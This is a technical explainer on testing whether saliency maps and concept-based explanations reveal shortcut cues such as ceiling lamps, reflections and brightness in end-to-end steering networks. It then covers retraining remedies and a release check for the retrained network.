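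*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome of the sanity check depends on the images used. It introduced tasks in which each picture contains two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and only one determines the label. One network learned to name the digit and another the shape. Ordinary gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the right object, and their maps differed from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, therefore passed the modified one.

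Passing a randomisation test doesn't make a map faithful. A program could seed a random number generator with the network's weights and display the resulting noise. The noise would change completely whenever the weights changed, so the program would pass, but its maps would be useless.

The tests remain in use despite these objections. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended both tests to networks that locate objects in an image. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised its own network, found that the maps changed greatly, and concluded that the network used the highlighted regions. That conclusion is too strong, because a large change only shows that the maps depend on the weights.

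### A steering test with a known answer

The tasks with two objects suggest a better test for a driving network, because the tester knows in advance which cue matters. An engineer can build one from existing recordings:

1. Paste a bright disc near the top of every training image, at a random horizontal position that has nothing to do with the lane.
2. Train network A to steer by the disc's position, and network B, with the same design and images, to steer by the lane.
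3. Move the disc and the lane separately in new images to confirm that each network follows the correct cue.
4. Compute VisualBackProp maps for both networks and compare the region-share scores of the disc and the lane.

A useful method should score the disc higher and the lane lower in A than in B. The engineer can repeat the test with a smaller or dimmer disc to find out when the method stops detecting it. Real lamps are a harder case because they correlate with the lane in the training data, and a network may use both cues.

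### Equal scores, opposite behaviour

Even a map that includes the head and satisfies its own definition may not predict how the car will react. Take two networks whose steering command depends on the brightness *x* of one lamp:

$$f(x)=x\qquad\qquad g(x)=3x-2x^2$$

Both networks give a command of 1 at *x* = 1 and 0 at *x* = 0. With the dark lamp as the baseline, integrated gradients assigns the lamp a score of 1 in both networks, because the score must equal the change in output.

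| Lamp brightness | Command from *f* | Command from *g* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 (the image explained) | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

Dimming the lamp by half would halve the first network's turn but leave the second network's command unchanged. Making the lamp 50% brighter would sharpen the first network's turn and straighten the second's. The score is correct only for the difference between a lamp that is off and one with a brightness of 1. To find out what happens under a brighter lamp, an engineer has to run the network on brighter images.

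### Shortcuts with no place in the image

Some shortcuts depend on the whole image or on inputs outside it. The simplest is overall brightness. Suppose that brightening every pixel by the same amount steers the car four degrees further right, and that all 13,200 positions in PilotNet's input contribute equally. Each pixel then accounts for 0.0003 degrees, and a 10 × 10 patch for 0.03 degrees. An occlusion or gradient map would be uniformly faint, and every region would have a region-share score of 1, which normally looks harmless.

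VisualBackProp can be more misleading when the network steers by the general light level. If the deepest layer's channels respond to that level, their average can be the same in every cell. Multiplying by a constant doesn't filter anything out, so the final map shows whatever the shallower layers picked up. These layers respond to contrast, so the map may highlight the lane lines even though the network isn't steering by them. To find this shortcut, the engineer can brighten and darken whole stored frames in small steps and plot the steering command against the brightness.

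A saliency map of the camera image can't show the influence of vehicle-state inputs such as speed. In the inertia problem that Codevilla and colleagues described, for example, the networks linked low speed with staying still. An engineer can measure the influence of speed by computing the gradient for the speed input, as for a pixel, or by changing the speed while keeping the image the same. If a network receives speed, every map needs one of these measurements beside it. Otherwise, an engineer may look in the image for a cue that isn't there.

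### Copying the previous action

A network that receives several frames at once can learn to repeat the driver's last command, because movement between the frames reveals it. At 30 frames a second, a driver who turns the wheel from 0 to 12 degrees in one second changes it by only 0.4 degrees per frame. Copying the previous command would therefore give a very small open-loop error, even though a car that only copied its own last command would never begin a turn.

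In *Fighting Fire with Fire*, Wen, Qian and colleagues (2022) studied this shortcut in the CARLA driving simulator. They trained each type of network three times by behavioural cloning, using stacks of seven frames without the car's speed. They tested the networks on 100 routes in the dense-traffic version of Codevilla and colleagues' NoCrash test. A timeout means that the car did not crash but failed to arrive in time.

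| Training method | Routes completed | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|
| Seven frames | 34.1% ± 7.5 | 36.1 ± 14.5 |
| Latest frame only | 13.1% ± 1.8 | 11.1 ± 2.9 |
| PrimeNet | 49.3% ± 3.6 | 12.0 ± 1.9 |
| DAgger, in which an expert supplies the correct action while the network drives | 42.7% ± 5.7 | 23.0 ± 7.1 |

The network with seven frames often stopped at a traffic light and never set off again, as expected if it was copying its last action. The network with only the latest frame rarely timed out, but it couldn't judge its own speed. When it failed, it had usually accelerated too much on a straight road and hit something.

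The team's remedy is PrimeNet, in which one part of the network makes a rough estimate of the correct action from the latest frame alone. The main part receives this estimate together with all seven frames. The estimate is itself a kind of shortcut, but it is based on the current view of the road. The network could still learn to copy the last action, but this is less likely because the estimate already provides a good answer.

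A small experiment with curves shows how strong this influence is. Wen and colleagues generated data from 1.5*x*⁵ + 2*x* for values of *x* between 0 and 1, where 1.5*x*⁴ + 2*x* looks almost the same. They gave one network *x*⁴ as a hint and tested it between 1 and 2, where the curves separate. Its error was 0.258 against the *x*⁴ curve and 9.062 against the *x*⁵ curve that had generated the data. With *x*⁵ as the hint, the network followed the correct curve. They acknowledge that a poor choice of hint can make performance worse.

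The team also compared activation maps from one convolutional layer in two scenes, one with a red traffic light and the other with a pedestrian. The map for the network trained on seven frames barely highlighted the pedestrian and didn't highlight the red light. The maps for PrimeNet and the network with only the latest frame highlighted both. The missing highlight is a useful warning, but it doesn't identify the shortcut, because a network that had never learned to recognise traffic lights could produce the same map.

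The maps are also a poor guide to which network drives well. For the network that received only the latest frame, they highlighted the right objects in both scenes, yet it completed the fewest routes. An engineer who chose a network by these maps alone could therefore have picked the worst one, though two scenes are too few to judge the method.

On an indoor track, a network that copies the previous action might even highlight the lane lines, because their movement from frame to frame reveals how the car was turning. To test for this, the engineer can keep the latest frame and replace the earlier ones with frames from another approach to the same place, where the car was turning the other way. If the steering command changes to match the replacement frames, the network is relying on past motion. The Guiyang team's Donkey Car networks that processed several frames could have copied in this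 way, but PilotNet can't because it receives only one frame and no previous command.

### A highlighted place can hide several cues

A saliency map shows where a cue may be, but not which property of that place the network uses. If the map highlights a lane line, the network could be responding to the line's colour, brightness, width or glare. Two networks could produce the same map even if one follows any line on the floor and the other follows only glossy blue tape.

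The effect of the tape's colour is easy to test in PilotNet because the network's input stores brightness in one plane and colour in the other two. The engineer can set the colour planes to neutral over the tape and leave the brightness plane unchanged. To remove the glare, the engineer needs a photograph of the same view under diffuse light and copies the tape from it into the original frame.

Suppose the network steers 10 degrees to the right in the original frame, 9.5 degrees after the colour is removed, and 4 degrees after the glare is removed. The network is then responding mainly to the glare, although the saliency map marked the tape. Control edits are still needed because the copied tape may also differ in sharpness or average brightness.

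A gradient map can narrow the possibilities beforehand if the program displays each input plane separately, but many programs add the three planes together and lose this information. VisualBackProp can't provide it either, just as it couldn't separate colour from depth on the roboracer car.

### Explaining a decision with named concepts

Concept-based methods try to identify what the network responded to by replacing the highlighted pixels with scores for ideas that a person can name. The Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) applies this approach to a full-size self-driving car. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues at MIT and the self-driving company Motional described it in a 2024 preprint, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, and *Nature* published the work in September 2026.

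The original planner doesn't receive camera images. A separate perception system first converts the sensor data into a list of objects and their positions. The planner encodes this scene as *h*, generates several possible paths τᵢ, gives each path a reward for how closely it resembles human driving, and picks the path with the highest reward. CW-Net replaces the last layer with a concept classifier *C* and a new reward layer *R*′:

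$$r'_i=R'\big(C(E(h,\tau_i))\big)$$

where *E* combines the scene with one possible path. The researchers trained *C* on labels such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist", and trained *R*′ to choose the same paths as the original planner. They left the other layers unchanged. Because every reward is calculated from the concept scores alone, the scores are part of the decision, whereas a saliency map is a separate calculation that may leave out something the network uses.

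In simulation, CW-Net drove almost as well as the original planner, with differences of less than 1%, but its concept labels were unreliable. On held-out data, their average accuracy was 54%. The classifier found 77% of the examples of a concept (recall), but only 23% of its detections were correct (precision).

The team then put CW-Net in a real car with a safety driver and found three cases in which the driver had misunderstood the planner.

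- The car kept stopping near a passenger pick-up area. The driver blamed the area, but the score for "close to another vehicle" was high. When the driver moved the car away from some parked vehicles, the score fell and the car set off.
- The car stopped beside a traffic cone while the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked, although no vehicle was there. After the team removed the cone, the car stopped in the same place with a similar pattern of scores.
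- The car always stopped for a cyclist, but the cyclist score stayed below 1%. A later analysis found that the planner had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist, and that a rule-based safety system had stopped the car.

The cyclist case is the most convincing because the team traced the failure to missing input features. In the first case, moving the car changed its position relative to both the parked vehicles and the pick-up area. That test also used a variant of the CW-Net design. Removing the cone ruled it out as the cause, but didn't reveal what made the planner respond as if a vehicle had stopped ahead. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that the method can identify the kind of training scene the planner matched, but not why it matched.

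In an online study of 120 people, one group received CW-Net's explanation of each case and the other received a generic one. The CW-Net group agreed less with the driver's mistaken belief, with an average rating of 3.37 compared with 5.46. The explanations therefore moved people's beliefs in the right direction in three selected cases, but the study doesn't show how often they would mislead people when the concept scores are wrong.

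Accounts differ on where the road tests took place. The preprint says all were on a closed course or private lot. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, a post for Motional by one of the paper's senior authors, says the team also collected data on public roads around Las Vegas. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* describes road tests on a private track and online studies based on situations recorded in Las Vegas. According to The Rundown AI's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, the project's website calls CW-Net a proof of concept, tested in few scenarios and with one type of planner, and says drivers needed time to interpret the percentages.

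A small camera-based network could use the same idea. Its convolutional layers could first estimate the car's distance from the lane centre and its angle to the lane, and the head could steer from these two numbers alone. The engineer could then compare each estimate with a measurement on the track. However, the convolutional layers could learn to use the ceiling lamps to estimate the distance, so the estimate itself would rely on a shortcut. Training would also require labels for both quantities, which ordinary behavioural cloning doesn't need.

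### Suspected shortcuts and unknown ones

Checking a cue the engineer already suspects is much easier than discovering one nobody has thought of. If the engineer suspects a lamp, they can outline it, compare its saliency score with the score it gets from an untrained network, and then paint it out. Painting it out measures the lamp's effect directly, so a misleading map wastes only a little time at this stage.

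Finding an unknown shortcut takes more steps. The map must highlight the cue, and the engineer must look at a frame where this happens and recognise the highlight as a problem. If the chances of these three steps succeeding are 80%, 70% and 50%, the search succeeds only 28% of the time. The last step is often the hardest, since a highlight on the far end of the track may look sensible when the network is responding to a reflection there. A search for a brightness shortcut would usually fail at the first step.

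Searching widely also produces false alarms. If an engineer tests 20 harmless regions and each has an independent 5% chance of looking suspicious, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The engineer should retest any suspicious region on new frames. Concept scores can also mislead in a broad search because they cover only the concepts on the designer's list. If a planner reacts to an unlisted object, the closest listed concept may get a high score.

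To find unknown shortcuts, it is better to start by testing how the network behaves than by looking at the maps. The engineer can cover each patch of the image in turn, vary the brightness of whole frames, swap backgrounds, and drive at different times of day. Any change that alters the steering when it shouldn't may reveal a shortcut, even one the maps never highlighted. Maps of the affected frames can then help locate the cue.

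A team can use a blind test to measure how well it finds shortcuts with saliency maps. One person trains ten networks, five on data with a hidden cue, such as a small sticker on the wall before each left turn, and edits images to confirm that those five use it. A colleague who knows only that half the networks have a planted shortcut examines the maps and picks five. Someone who guesses has a 1 in 252 chance of picking all five correctly but about a 10% chance of getting at least four right, so four correct answers would be weak evidence that the maps helped. Repeating the test with a colleague who knows to look for a sticker would show how much success depends on suspecting the right cue beforehand.

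## Retraining the network and checking it again

If intervention tests confirm that a network steers partly by the ceiling lamps, their reflections or the brightness of the room, the engineer can crop the cue out of the images, break its link with the steering by recording new laps or editing the training images, or penalise the network for attending to anything but the road. Every remedy requires retraining, and none fully stops the network from using more than one of the three cues.

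| Remedy | Lamps as landmarks | Reflections | Brightness | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop at the horizon | Closed | Open | Open | Some distant track |
| Record with different lamps on | Weakened | Weakened | Weakened | Recording time |
| Record in both directions | Weakened | Weakened | Weakened | Twice the laps; can add new landmarks |
| Brighten and darken training images at random | Open | Open | Closed for uniform changes | Very little |
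| Swap ceilings between training images | Closed | Open | Open | Visible seams |
| Paint random glare on the floor | Open | Weakened | Open | Can hide the lane |
| Penalise attention outside the road | Weakened | Open | Open | A road mask for every image |

### Cropping out the ceiling

With a level camera, everything higher than the lens appears above the horizon and the whole floor appears below it, so cropping at the horizon removes every lamp and keeps all of the track. The crop needs a margin because the car pitches when it accelerates. The roboracer camera's 120 rows cover 42 degrees, so a pitch of two degrees moves the horizon by about six rows. With the camera 15 centimetres above the floor, cropping six rows lower removes the floor beyond 4.3 metres, which hardly matters when the car is moving at 0.9 metres a second.

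The crop doesn't stop lamps from affecting the camera's automatic exposure, so the engineer should also fix the exposure.

Reflections also remain after the crop, and the network can rely on them entirely in place of the lamp. In the earlier worked example, the lamp cue always matched the correct steering, and the lane cue matched it in 90% of frames. Suppose the lamp's reflection also matches the correct steering in every frame. After the crop, least squares gives the reflection a weight of 1 and the lane a weight of 0. The training error is still zero and no lamp appears on the map, but the car still goes straight at every bend when the lamps are off.

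### Recording under varied light

If the lamps are off in a fraction *q* of the training frames, least squares gives the lane a weight *b* and the lamp a weight *a* of

$$b=\frac{q}{0.1+0.9q},\qquad a=1-0.9\,b$$

With the lamps off in half of the frames, the lane gets 0.91 and the lamp 0.18. The lamp keeps some weight because it still helps in the frames where glare hides the lane.

The lamp's weight falls to zero only if the lamps are sometimes misleading. If each view of the lamps occurs equally often with left and right turns, least squares assigns a weight of 0 to the lamp and 1 to the lane. An engineer can get closer to this balance by turning or shifting a portable track under the lamps between sessions. Driving in both directions has the same effect in a symmetrical hall. In other halls, the two directions show different views of the ceiling, and the network can learn a second set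 of landmarks.

Switching real lamps also moves the reflections and changes the light level, so this remedy acts on all three routes at once.

### Randomising light and background in training

Multiplying each training image by a random factor, say between 0.5 and 1.5, without changing its steering command breaks the link between overall brightness and steering. Rescaling every image by its own average and spread, as Teti and colleagues did, also cancels uniform changes in brightness. Neither step affects the other two routes, because a lamp or a reflection is still brighter than its surroundings.

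To keep the network from steering by ceiling landmarks, a program can replace the ceiling in each frame with the ceiling from a randomly chosen frame. For reflections, it can paint bright patches at random places on the floor, ideally after filling in the real glare as the Guiyang team did.

These edits must not change the correct steering. If a painted patch covers the only visible lane line, the correct steering can no longer be determined from the image. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, measured the effect of such faulty edits on a bird classifier whose training photographs had two spurious cues, the background and a watermark. With edits that varied only the background, accuracy on the hardest group of images was 93.4%. When 5% of the edits also swapped in the wrong kind of bird, it fell to 63.4%. Alavi recommends auditing a random sample of the edits. He also recommends editing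 every training image, because a simulated linear model kept relying on the edited cues when he edited only half of its training data.

### An early attempt to suppress distractions

ALVINN-type networks had trouble in heavy traffic and on city streets, where many objects resemble lane markings and road edges. *Using a Saliency Map for Active Spatial Selective Attention* (Baluja and Pomerleau, 1994) describes a network that filters its own input. Its hidden layer performs the task, and an extra set of weights uses the hidden activations to predict the next image. Prediction errors don't adjust the hidden layer, so it holds only the information the task requires. When the next image arrives, the program dims the parts that differ from the prediction, which should include any distraction that appears at random.

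In one task, the network had to locate a slightly tilted line in an image of 30 × 32 cells. The distractor was a second line that differed only in position and tilt. With one distractor in training and testing, the map reduced the total error over 10,000 test images from 80,668 to 26,178, or from about 8 to 2.6 positions per image. When the test images had no distractor, the map increased the error from 14,336 to 18,696, because wrong predictions distorted a clean input.

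Baluja and Pomerleau tested their method only on synthetic images and named road following as the next step. The method would probably not stop a network from steering by a ceiling lamp. The lamp moves predictably from frame to frame, and a network that steers by it must represent it in the hidden layer, so the filter would not remove it.

### Training the attention map directly

In *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models*, Porres, Xiao and colleagues (2024) instead trained a driving network to attend to regions that people had chosen. They started with CIL++, which takes the car's speed, a route command and images from three cameras, and outputs steering and acceleration. Its convolutional layers pass their features to four attention layers.

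For every training image, the CARLA simulator supplied a mask of the vehicles, pedestrians, traffic lights, signs, lane markings and road borders within 20 or 40 metres. The team shrank each mask to the grid of the attention map and rescaled it to add up to 1. If *M*ⱼ is the mask's value in cell *j* and *A*ⱼ is the last layer's average attention there, the added loss is, apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero,

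$$L_{\text{att}}=\sum_j M_j\ln\frac{M_j}{A_j}$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match. If only a quarter of the attention falls inside the marked regions, but it has the same pattern as the mask there, the loss is ln 4, or about 1.39. The team multiplied this loss by 10 before adding it to the driving loss, which can't exceed 2 when both outputs stay within their range, so training strongly favors matching the mask. The mask is used to compute the loss during training, so the car doesn't need one when it drives.

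| Training data | Routes completed without guidance | Routes completed with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 16% | 65% |
| 14 hours | 41% | 79% |
| 55 hours | 70% | 73% |

The networks in the first two rows drove in an unfamiliar town and new weather, while those in the last row had a different test with multi-lane roads. With 55 hours of data, the three-point gain is smaller than the spread between repeated tests. But the guided network had fewer infractions, and its infraction score rose from 0.51 to 0.70, where 1 means none. The repeated tests varied the traffic but not the training seed, so they don't show how much the results would change if the networks were trained again with a different seed.

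Guidance also worked better than masking the input. Multiplying the camera images by a predicted mask gave 66% with 14 hours of data, and supplying the mask as an extra input plane gave 42%. Guidance still gave 71% when the training masks were deliberately flawed. Guided networks trained in two kinds of weather did about as well as unguided ones trained in four.

Porres and colleagues describe the unguided model's maps as "far from human-readable" even when it drove perfectly, so an unreadable map is poor evidence of a shortcut. The guided network's maps are much clearer, but the added loss trained it to produce clear maps. Its driving in a new town is better evidence of improvement, though the team did not change individual cues to see which ones the network had stopped using.

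PilotNet has no attention layer, but an engineer can penalise its input gradient outside a road mask:

$$L=\big(F(x)-a\big)^2+\lambda\sum_{p\,\notin\,\text{road}}\left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_p}\right)^2$$

Here *a* is the recorded command and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Reflections lie on the road, inside the mask, so neither version of this remedy discourages the network from using them.

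### Newer sources of guidance

In *AEGIS*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used predictions of where human drivers look to guide the attention of a network trained by reinforcement learning. They recorded the gaze of 20 people during 600 minutes of driving in virtual reality, which gave 1.2 million frames. The network controlled only the throttle and brake while a separate controller steered, so the study provides no evidence about steering shortcuts.

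*End-to-End Visual Autonomous Parking via Control-Aided Attention* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes a parking network that learns an attention map without human guidance, using the gradients of its own control commands. The paper reports better parking than earlier systems in simulation. However, if a network already relies on a lamp to steer, the gradient may be large at the lamp, and this training could strengthen the shortcut.

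*Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) adds a loss that encourages diverse feature maps. It reports an 8% higher driving score, 10% higher route completion, and maps that better match boxes drawn around high-risk objects.

### Why a better map is weak evidence of repair

Researchers often present a more focused map as a sign that training has worked. *Latent-WAM* (2026), for example, shows attention concentrated on lane markings and drivable areas, while a baseline trained without one of its techniques, geometric distillation, scattered attention over the background. But a network can produce a good map and keep its shortcut:

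- **VisualBackProp.** Suppose a lamp channel has an activation of 1 and a weight of 1 in the steering head. If training reduces the activation to 0.01 and raises the weight to 100, the lamp contributes as much as before but looks a hundred times fainter in that layer's average.
- **Gradient penalty.** The penalty is zero for a lamp whose effect has saturated, because the gradient there is zero.
- **Attention loss.** Porres and colleagues applied their loss to the last of four attention layers. The earlier layers have already mixed information between positions, so a cell on the road can carry information about a lamp.

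Last-layer attention also did badly in a direct test. In *Attention Is Not Relevance*, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026) removed objects one at a time from more than 80,000 simulated scenes and measured how the planned speed and path changed. They compared three ways of using attention to identify the objects that mattered, and the last layer's weights had the lowest recall and precision. Their model receives a list of objects instead of camera images, so the result may not fully apply to CIL++.

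In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained tumour classifiers on brain scans, with and without a loss that makes Grad-CAM maps consistent when an image is flipped or cropped. The map's strongest point fell inside the tumour in 36% of scans with the loss and 27% without it. Of three measures of faithfulness, one improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. The study used one dataset and one random seed, but it shows that a map can move towards the right region without becoming a consistently better guide to what the network uses.

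Guidance from explanations can still help. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) added spurious features to its training data and found that models trained with explanations did best on clean test data. Engineers need this kind of evidence of how a network performs without the cue.

### When another shortcut takes over

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, pasted cars onto urban or rural backgrounds and added a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the object each matched the type of car in 95% of the training images. A standard classifier lost 14.6 percentage points of accuracy when only the background was mismatched and 11.3 when only the object was. A method that corrected for the background reduced the background loss to 4.2 points but raised the object loss to 26.9.

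Style transfer, the remedy that helped most in Guiyang, had a similar side effect. It made a photograph classifier rely less on texture but more on a watermark that it associated with cardboard boxes. The watermark raised the classifier's accuracy on boxes by 36 points, compared with 30 without style transfer.

Alavi explains part of this with a linear model of the cues. Suppose the lane has a strength of 1, the lamp 0.8 and the reflection 1.2. The model adds the strengths of cues that indicate the correct turn and subtracts those of misleading cues, and the network turns correctly if the total is positive.

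| Situation | All cues in use | Lamp removed | Lamp and reflection removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the reflection misleads | 0.6 | −0.2 | 1 |
| Lamp and reflection both mislead | −1 | −0.2 | 1 |

Removing the lamp improves the worst total but creates a new error, because the lamp's effect had outweighed the reflection's. The bird photographs showed the same pattern. Varying only the background raised accuracy on the hardest group from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered it from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Varying both raised accuracy on the hardest group to 98.2%. An engineer who fixes the lamps should therefore retest reflections and brightness, even if they had little effect before.

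### A release check

The engineer should write the check before retraining and run it on the old network first. If the old network passes, the check can't show that retraining repaired anything.

1. **Repeat the same edits on the same frames.** Paint out the lamps, the reflections and both together, and change the brightness of the whole image. Then repeat the edits on 60 frames from new laps, because the engineer may have tuned the remedy to the old ones. Record the change in steering angle as well as any crashes. In one of Alavi's tests with eight redundant cues, changing one cue rarely altered the classifier's decision, although a finer measure detected all eight.
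2. **Set the limit from control edits.** Lusvarghi and Gozalvez counted an object as relevant only if removing it had a larger effect than 99% of the random variation they measured. For the car, the limit can be the 99th percentile of the changes from control patches. If the lamps matter no more than the controls, the chance that three or more of 60 frames exceed this limit is about 2%, so the rule can allow two, provided they come from different bends.
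3. **Add a limit in degrees.** A network that reacts strongly to every edit would have a high control limit and pass too easily. An average change of one degree, uncorrected, moves a car with 26 centimetres between its axles about 3.4 centimetres sideways over a metre, which is a reasonable maximum on a narrow track.
4. **Confirm that the lane still matters.** Shifting the lane lines in the image should change the steering in the expected direction. A network that has learned almost nothing would pass the lamp test.
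5. **Drive under changed lighting.** Include at least one arrangement of lamps that never occurred in training. If the car completes 59 laps without a crash, its crash rate is below 5% per lap with 95% confidence, assuming the laps are independent. At 12 or 13 seconds a lap, that takes about 12 minutes for each lighting condition. Report each condition separately.
6. **Use new maps only to look for new suspects.** A clean map should not count towards a pass. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that heatmaps make it hard to judge cues that overlap in the image, such as background texture and a colour cast. Brightness overlaps with everything.

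A passing result applies only to the network tested, so the engineer has to repeat the whole check on any retrained network, even one trained on the same data with a different random seed. If a network fails, the engineer should use new frames and another unfamiliar lighting arrangement for the next check, since the old ones will have influenced the repair.
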